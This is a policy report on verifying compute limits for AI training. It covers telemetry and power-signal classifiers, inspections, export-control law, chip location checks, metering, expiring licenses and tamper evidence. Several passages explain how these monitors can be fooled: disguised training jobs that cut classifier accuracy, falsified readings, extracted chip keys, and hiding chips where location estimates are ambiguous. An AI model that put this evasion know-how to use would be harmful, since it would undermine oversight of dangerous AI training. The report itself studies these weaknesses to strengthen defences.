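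*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a classifier can recognize training from the power, temperature and activity readings that chips already produce. In 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would depend on this kind of monitoring.

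The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they designed disguised training jobs, improved the classifier, and tested it on kinds of disguise it hadn't seen. On the hardest of these, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Unlike an honest customer, a company evading a license has a reason to disguise its jobs, and it may study the classifier first. High accuracy on ordinary jobs is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will catch the jobs regulators most need to find.

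A cloud provider can collect readings that its customers can't alter, but a company that owns its chips could falsify the readings before an inspector saw them. Chips could be built to protect the readings from tampering, or inspectors could attach their own sensors.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stands out because the chip regularly stops to update the model's parameters. After they added disguised jobs to the classifier's examples and wrote an extra rule, it caught at least 98 percent of each kind of disguised training they tried.

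The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A run that would normally take 69 million chip-hours would take about 97 million to 226 million, so a developer that fooled the classifier would stand out more in the billing records.

An inspector can also look for undeclared work without predicting how an operator might disguise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, first recorded the work an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. In a day of testing on one H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

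That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 30,000 would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of the chips or act only when several trigger alarms together. They would also have to control the original recording, because an operator who corrupts it could make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. A recording that only leaves out some permitted work would cause constant alarms, so the error would be obvious. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

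Both studies that used current probes recorded developers' fine-tuning methods, but not reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which is the same activity as inference. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the difference between training and inference that these monitoring methods rely on may become harder to see.

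### Electricity, heat and satellite images

Utilities measure how much electricity a data center uses, and authorities can use that to roughly estimate how many chips are running. Using the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips, a run of 69 million chip-hours would consume at least 87 million kilowatt-hours before cooling. But a climate simulation on the same chips could use as much electricity, so a monthly bill wouldn't show which of the two they ran.

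A power meter that takes readings often enough might detect a large training run. In each step of the run, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the whole site's consumption rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which inspectors could fit to the cable entering the building without access to the chips.

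In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At that rate, checking every five minutes would set off about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything. Combining the evidence over a whole day works better. The method then caught at least 87 percent of runs even with the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, and its false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

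These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues generated the training and inference signals from mathematical models, and had to choose many of the inference values themselves. The meter also detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment or software with a similar cycle could trigger it.

Satellite and thermal images can help authorities find undeclared data centers. Large data centers give off a lot of heat, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared imaging can detect it. These images don't show who owns the chips inside or what the chips are being used for.

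Smaller sites are harder to detect. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that governments can count on finding secret data centers and would rather track the chips themselves. Under that approach, images are a backup for cases where chips have gone missing.

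### Inspectors on site

Inspections could begin immediately, because they need little equipment. Inspectors would count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. They could also check how the chips are connected, which affects whether the chips can train a large model together.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. A site could, for example, divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that users send and receive, so the site could still serve customers, but they could not carry the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment but not the code. Operators could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology.

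To find out how the chips have been used, inspectors can ask the operator for a log of all its work. They could then rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log, ideally in a separate data center that both sides trust with the code. Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be difficult to set up. Inspectors would need to verify only enough jobs that the remaining chip-hours couldn't add up to a forbidden run.

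Verifying most of a data center's chip use can still leave enough unverified for a large training run. A site with 30,000 chips has about 263 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors verify 90 percent of them, the remaining 26 million are too few for a run of 10^26 operations at the rate used here, but enough for almost four runs of 10^25.

| Limit on training | Chip-hours needed | Share of the year's chip-hours that inspectors must verify |
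|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (American laws) | 69 million | 74 percent |
| 10^25 (EU) | 6.9 million | 97.4 percent |
| 10^24 (MIRI's draft treaty) | 0.69 million | 99.7 percent |

At MIRI's faster rate per chip, the required shares would be even higher. Better algorithms also make the inspectors' job harder, because they require a lower threshold, which leaves less room for unverified work. Scher and Thiergart conclude that this kind of verification looks difficult against a determined government, though they think inspectors with enough access could make up for much of the missing technology.

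### Several providers, or none

A provider can add up a customer's work across all of its own data centers. When work is spread over several providers or countries, each sees only part of it, so the total is harder to establish. This problem matters more as training across distant sites improves. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could contribute to one large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites.

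Heim and colleagues recommend that providers share limited information about their largest customers in a way that protects trade secrets and complies with competition law. They also want providers to record how fast each customer uses compute as well as the total, since an unusually high rate can be a reason to investigate before the total reaches a threshold. They add that few companies can supply frontier-scale computing, which limits how widely a developer can spread a very large run. This limit was more reassuring when a dangerous model clearly needed 10^26 operations. If the requirement falls to 10^24, many more providers will be able to supply enough computing to train one.

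The bank analogy fails when the developer owns the data center. Google and Meta run their own, and others have close financial ties to their suppliers, as Anthropic has with Amazon. In these cases, the company keeping the records may gain from hiding a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections, and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

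These companies have information about how their hardware is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. To do that, the company presumably has to know which jobs are running and where, and a regulator could ask for a list of them. But without a sensor or an inspection, the regulator would have to trust that the list was complete.

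### What American law asks for

The US government has mainly tried to collect information about cloud providers' foreign customers. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those that trained very large models. The reporting requirement came from an executive order by President Biden that has since been revoked. Critics, including a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, said that checking all foreign customers would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems and hurt American providers abroad.

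The proposal wouldn't have covered American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers at frontier scale, but thought this would probably require a new law, because the emergency powers behind the proposal apply only to dealings with foreigners.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there began to serve China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released an interim rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company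 headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is the peak capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At the rate used here, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, about a year for 10^25, and 39 days for 10^24. The rule is therefore much stricter than the American thresholds for training, although it applies only to companies from particular countries. It also counts capacity across linked data centers that share their work, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among connected buildings.

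Exporters must keep records of a data center's customer checks, including who owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data center refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. This gives data centers abroad a strong reason to answer questions that American officials might have no power to ask them directly.

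Officials can usually enforce the rule with billing and ownership records, because the license depends on who gets the computing power and how much. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so an operator claiming the exemption may also have to show what its chips are running.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its authority, apparently because it thought it needed more authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. If a court disagrees, the government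 will need Congress to pass the bill or a similar one. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers are trying to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, and that one proposal would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

Other governments can collect some of this information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two could help officials spot a site that uses far more electricity than its declared chips would need.

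Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release. The Energy Department would publish a report every three months on each AI data center's finances, energy and water use, heat output, emissions, noise and jobs. To check the information, the department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect the sites.

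The list omits the number of chips, the customers and the kind of work, because the bill is mostly about how data centers affect workers and neighbors. Quarterly energy totals would also be far too coarse for the method that Kimpson and colleagues propose. But the list is a minimum, so the department could ask for more. If the department added chip counts and customers' chip-hours, inspectors already visiting a site to check its water and electricity use could check those too.

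## What chips can report or enforce

Engineers have proposed ways for AI chips to prove where they are, what condition they are in and how much computation they have done. Unlike billing records and power sensors, this evidence could still be available after a chip is moved to another country. In some designs, a chip would stop working unless someone renewed its permission to run.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates such mechanisms on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists as a product or working prototype. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to a working version. None of the mechanisms below was "currently deployable" in April 2026.

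| Mechanism | What the chip would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification by signal timing | Prove that it is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Near-term in software; requires R&D if it must resist physical tampering |
| Signed reports (attestation) | Prove its identity and condition | Near-term using existing features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile government |
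| On-chip metering | Count its operations | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licenses | Slow down or stop without renewed permission | Requires R&D; politically speculative when outsiders can disable chips |
| Sealed guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Check and restrict its work by agreed rules | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval by several governments | Refuse to start a large training run until all of them sign | Speculative |

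### Locating a chip by timing

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. A trusted server, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip no farther away than:

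300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Signals in optical fiber move at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km. The operator can't prepare an answer in advance because the random number changes each time.

The operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the cause might be distance or a congested network. With several servers, officials can draw a circle around each one to mark the farthest the chip could be, then look for the chip where the circles overlap.

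*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the subject from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a server is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Precision matters most near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need the chip's reply within one millisecond to rule out that the chip is across the border.

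A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply. A chip that doesn't reply might have been smuggled, but it might also be broken or sitting in a warehouse.

The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If smugglers extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their physical differences instead of by a key. This method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but a regulator would need it to work on hundreds of thousands.

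### Signed reports of identity and condition

The signature in a timing check is a simple form of attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report about itself. Nvidia's H100 already has the parts for attestation. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware (the basic software that controls it) has a valid signature. A protected area of the server's main processor then verifies the chip's report.

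Such a report can show that a chip is genuine and is running approved firmware. Nvidia designed the feature for customers who share cloud machines with strangers, not for inspectors who distrust the machine's owner. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the feature doesn't protect the chip from physical attack, and the existing versions couldn't cover a job spread over many chips. A report from one chip would therefore reveal little about a training run that uses thousands. Nvidia has suggested that a later generation would cover such jobs.

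Nvidia has started using signed reports to track its products. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects each chip's power use, temperature, condition, configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. The chip signs the data with a certificate that Nvidia installs during manufacturing, and the software sends the data to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia and US officials can check the data against the site named in the export license.

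Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for managing data centers. Nvidia later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, it extended the requirement to all "neocloud" customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Ansari's "near-term" rating for these mechanisms is therefore somewhat out of date.

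### CSET's study of location verification

Smuggling is the main reason for interest in tracking chips. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the October 1 arrest of a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers, using documents for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains why such schemes are hard to catch. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

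Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips all worked at the H100 rate used earlier and sat in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in under a week. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, reports a much higher estimate from Epoch AI of about two million chips over the same two years. The two figures may not count the same kinds of chips. More fundamentally, Feldgoise cautions that researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have found, and nobody knows what share of the total those are.

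Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to locate exported chips: having inspectors visit, having owners mail chips in, having owners show them on video, having owners run inventory software, and having the chips report their own positions. The last group includes GPS, methods based on a chip's network connections, and timing, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

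The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timing checks and inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The result is strong if the scenarios include the ways smugglers would actually respond, which nobody can know before a real system is running. CSET recommends timing checks plus a small number of inspections. It wants the Commerce Department to start by accepting any method that meets the four criteria.

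The network itself might be cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites IAPS's estimate that setting up several dozen landmark servers and maintaining them for several years would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 32 H100s. Investigating the leads would cost extra. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites a wider range from CSET of 39 to 500 landmarks.

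R Street also describes CSET's comparison of ways to produce the chip's signature. Ordinary software would be the cheapest and least secure option, while new hardware would be the most secure but wouldn't help with chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware, which can run on many existing chips, though not every chip under export controls has the protected area it needs.

### The Chip Security Act

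Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Its supporters cited a congressional report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

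The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. The department could choose timing checks, or accept periodic site audits or statements from the companies instead. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill. The last column shows the latest dates if the committee's version became law in December 2026.

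| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

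Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The bill would allow but not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, officials would struggle to tell which chips had stopped reporting.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff were more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, according to Foster,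 they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the outlet's request for comment.

Foster's account is secondhand, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. Nvidia requires its foreign cloud customers to run location software, so it can't easily maintain that tracking is impossible. The association could still be right that nobody has tested timing checks on a global scale against smugglers who know how the checks work.

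Congress is close to passing the bill as part of its annual defense legislation. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to include it, along with two other bills on chip exports. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century. But as of December 4, negotiators hadn't released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

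People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed little. The final version is set to accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring," but CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough. If the Commerce Department accepts a weak tool, companies could comply with the law without giving officials reliable evidence of where their chips are.

### Security, privacy and lost sales

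R Street, a think tank that favors limited regulation, argues that tracking would give hackers two new targets. They could attack the chip's protected area, which would need a connection to the outside world. They could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or distort the location estimates by manipulating network delays. R Street also warns that smugglers could place chips where the estimates are ambiguous.

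The damage from an attack would depend on what the system can do. If a landmark can only send a number and receive a signature, attackers who disrupt it could leave investigators without information or create false leads, but they wouldn't necessarily gain access to a customer's model. A flaw in the chip's new firmware would be more serious, because the chip's protected area also guards customers' data and code. Outside researchers should therefore be able to examine that firmware before a regulator requires it.

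*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about claims that the H20 chip had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The Chip Security Act would let officials learn where a chip is, but it doesn't require a way to shut the chip down remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which makes a chip work only in certain places.

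A simple timing check is also less intrusive than Fleet Intelligence because it discloses only a chip's approximate location. Fleet Intelligence also collects power and temperature readings, the kind of data that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognize training. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user of the software, but it might be able to use these readings to work out what some customers are doing. This may appeal to regulators who want evidence of training, but not to customers worried about trade secrets.

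Buyers who dislike being tracked might choose another supplier. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, gives a similar warning in Townhall. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. Tiahrt fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

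The satellite case is a good reason to let the Commerce Department change technical requirements without a new law. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They cover sales inside China, where export controls already keep customers from buying Nvidia's best chips, so they don't show how a buyer in Malaysia or France would react to a location check. Nvidia's new requirement will provide better evidence. If neoclouds outside the United States accept it and keep buying, tracking alone probably won't drive many customers away. A remote shutdown would worry them much more.

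### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering would count a chip's operations, which a location check can't do, and either report the total or stop the chip at a limit. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest design would adapt counters that chips already have. The H100 records its operations, memory use, power and the data it exchanges with other chips. Engineers included these counters to find faults and improve performance. Software can reach them through the firmware, so a dishonest owner might be able to falsify the readings. Ansari recommends the counters for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate.

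A second design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would control circuitry that the chip needs. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop that circuitry and the chip would produce errors. The published design uses fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

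This design's main strength is that an attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but every block is exposed on the chip's surface. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add defenses against attackers who read secrets from a circuit's power use or disrupt the circuit with a sudden voltage change.

The third design would put the meter in a separate, sealed processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure. It might also slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

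A count of one chip's operations wouldn't show whether the chip had taken part in a large training run. When 20,000 chips perform 10^26 operations together, each does 5 × 10^21. At the working rate used earlier, an H100 would reach that total after 145 days of any steady work, including answering users' questions. Officials would also need to know which chips had worked together, so a useful meter has to track data passing between chips.

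Another proposal would have the chip's firmware regularly save the model's weights and compute a short digital fingerprint of them, as evidence of the training. Inspectors would choose some chips, take two saved versions and rerun the training between them. If the result matched the later version, the developer had probably described that part of the run honestly. Like rerunning jobs from an operator's log, this would require a computing cluster that both sides trust, and researchers haven't yet developed methods that are both efficient and provably secure.

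*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If development started in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into widespread use between late 2031 and early 2034.

This is a long time at the current pace of algorithmic progress. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today will require about 2.4 × 10^23 after five and a half years. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could perform that many in under six months. Meters would then have to be in small groups of chips as well as in large data centers, and the untracked chips sold before 2031 would still be usable.

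### Licenses that expire

A government could give every chip a license that lasts, for example, three months. A small processor on the chip would hold the signed license and check its date. When the license expired, the chip would slow down or stop until the authorities issued a new one. Smugglers could still steal a chip, but it would be of little use after three months if the authorities refused to renew its license.

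RAND has described one version of chip licensing that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel has used a similar approach commercially, selling processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock. At 1 percent performance, a cluster of 20,000 unlicensed H100s would do the work of 200 and need about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations. But it could still perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 145 days. If training dangerous models comes to require that little compute, unlicensed chips would have to stop working completely.

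An expiring license doesn't require a permanent internet connection, because an owner could bring the renewal into the data center on a disk. A chip kept offline to avoid timing checks would otherwise keep working, but with an expiring license it stops unless the license is renewed.

The political objections are much greater than those to location checks. Whoever issues the licenses could shut down another country's AI developers, along with any hospitals and banks that used the same chips. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has no power to switch off a country's reactors. Some proposals would therefore require a majority of several governments, or all of them, to approve certain operations. That protects against one government abusing the power, but if approval had to be unanimous, any member could block a run that the others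 considered safe. Nobody has worked out what should happen if a government doesn't answer.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The bill would go well beyond the Chip Security Act and depend on features that still need research and development.

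### The sealed guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), expands the sealed meter into a general system for checking compliance with rules. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a protected enclosure and read all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

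The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a training run used a certain amount of compute, or that a developer used a particular set of data. It could also help show that no secret training run took place. If a group of chips could perform at most 10^24 operations in a month, and the guarantee processors accounted for all of those operations as inference, the chips had no capacity left for training. Inspectors could accept this without seeing the model or its users' questions.

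The rules would be in software, so governments could change a compute limit without replacing the chips. People would therefore want to know who could change the rules. The FlexHEG proposal recommends open designs for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can check it for hidden functions.

They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Strong physical protection could take several years. They have also backed away from the original idea that chips would enforce every rule automatically, partly because countries would see this as violating their sovereignty.

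### Tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof

No chip can resist every attack by someone who owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari argues that chips don't need to, and that the right level of protection depends on the attacker.

A company trying to avoid license fees will probably look for software flaws, and signed firmware and similar defenses can prevent most attacks of that kind. A well-funded criminal group might also measure a chip's power use to extract its keys, or disturb its voltage so that it accepts a false license. Designers can't rule out these attacks, but they can aim to make them more expensive than complying with the rules. Some chipmakers are already adding physical defenses for other reasons. AMD, for example, is building protection for the back of the silicon into its chips (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*).

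A government can go further and rewire a chip with a beam of ions, but only one chip at a time, so altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Against such an opponent, Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware, which leaves signs of interference for inspectors to find. The IAEA's seals on nuclear material work in a similar way, since a country can break one but can't easily hide that it did.

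Random inspection makes this approach more powerful than it sounds. Suppose an operator altered 1,000 chips in a cluster of 20,000, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about a month. If inspectors examined 60 chips at random, the chance that all 60 were unaltered would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 5 percent

Inspectors would therefore have a 95 percent chance of examining at least one altered chip. They would still have to recognize the damage, and the operator must not be able to swap the chips before the inspection.

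Tamper evidence is less useful against smugglers, because nobody will inspect a stolen chip in a secret data center. Tamper evidence also doesn't help if a government plants a flaw in the design or at the factory, because every chip would then have the same flaw and none would look altered. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments. Rival countries would need to inspect the factories and designs as well as the finished chips.

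### Finding smuggled chips and finding training runs

Location verification mainly helps enforce export controls. It can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, or produce a lead when the chip stops responding. But it doesn't identify who is using a chip that is still where it should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China.

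That gap already matters. Fernholz describes an analysis by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, who found traces of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The developers may have used smuggled chips, or they may have rented chips in another country. The rented chips would all have passed a location check. The November rule on remote access instead uses customer records to address rentals.

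The Chip Security Act would do even less to enforce a domestic training license, because it covers only chips that go abroad. An American developer could perform 10^26 operations in Texas without triggering any of its requirements. The act also wouldn't affect most of the chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install new firmware.

A register of chips with regular location checks could help enforce an international limit on training. Inspectors can only check the data centers they know about, and they could use the register to find others. To find out whether a site was training a model, they would also need meters, guarantee processors or methods that work from outside the chip. For the next several years, they would have to rely on the outside methods, which are cloud records, power sensors and visits.

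### Trials that would settle the matter

A realistic trial could settle much of the dispute about location checks. Researchers could put several thousand chips in commercial data centers in different countries, including some near China's border. They would secretly move some chips, switch off others, and give a few hundred to a team of skilled attackers with a laboratory and full knowledge of the system. An independent group would then try to locate every chip from the signals alone.

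False alarms would matter as much as missed chips. If the Commerce Department tracked a million chips and 1 percent failed their checks each month for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 false leads a month to follow. The trial should also record how much it costs to fool the system. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so smugglers would pay $1,000 to extract a chip's key, but most wouldn't pay $50,000.

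Metering needs a different trial. A team would use a cluster of perhaps 1,000 metered chips for a mix of training, inference and other work, and try to hide one large run by splitting it up or disguising it. Inspectors would then estimate the size of the biggest run from the chips' signed reports alone. If they were often wrong by a factor of ten, regulators couldn't use the meters to enforce a compute threshold. But nobody can hold this trial until a chip company builds a prototype.

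## How rules can adjust as training becomes more efficient

Training budgets keep growing, so more models pass a fixed compute threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods let developers reach a known dangerous ability with less compute, so models with that ability fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call this a dilemma for regulators. If regulators lower the threshold to keep covering models with that ability, they also cover start-ups and academics, who must then meet requirements meant for the largest companies.

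### Three thresholds over three years

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run is 10^26 operations today and grows fivefold a year, at the top of the recent trend. Suppose also that today's run is the first to produce some dangerous ability, and that the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of three each year, a fairly cautious rate.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
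|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Compute needed for the ability | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threshold lowered with efficiency | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Threshold at one tenth of the largest run | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

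After three years, the fixed threshold covers runs up to 125 times its size, many of them ordinary by then. It still misses every model that has the ability but was trained with between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations. At MIRI's price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, those runs cost between $3.7 million and $100 million.

The lowered threshold catches all of these models, as long as regulators know how fast the requirement is falling. But it covers every run between 3.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^28 operations, so officials would have to deal with a great many developers to control one ability.

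A threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run keeps covering the models most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. After about ten months, it no longer covers every model with the original ability, because the compute needed for that ability has fallen below a tenth of the largest run. After three years, a developer could use 340 times the compute the ability requires and still be under the threshold.

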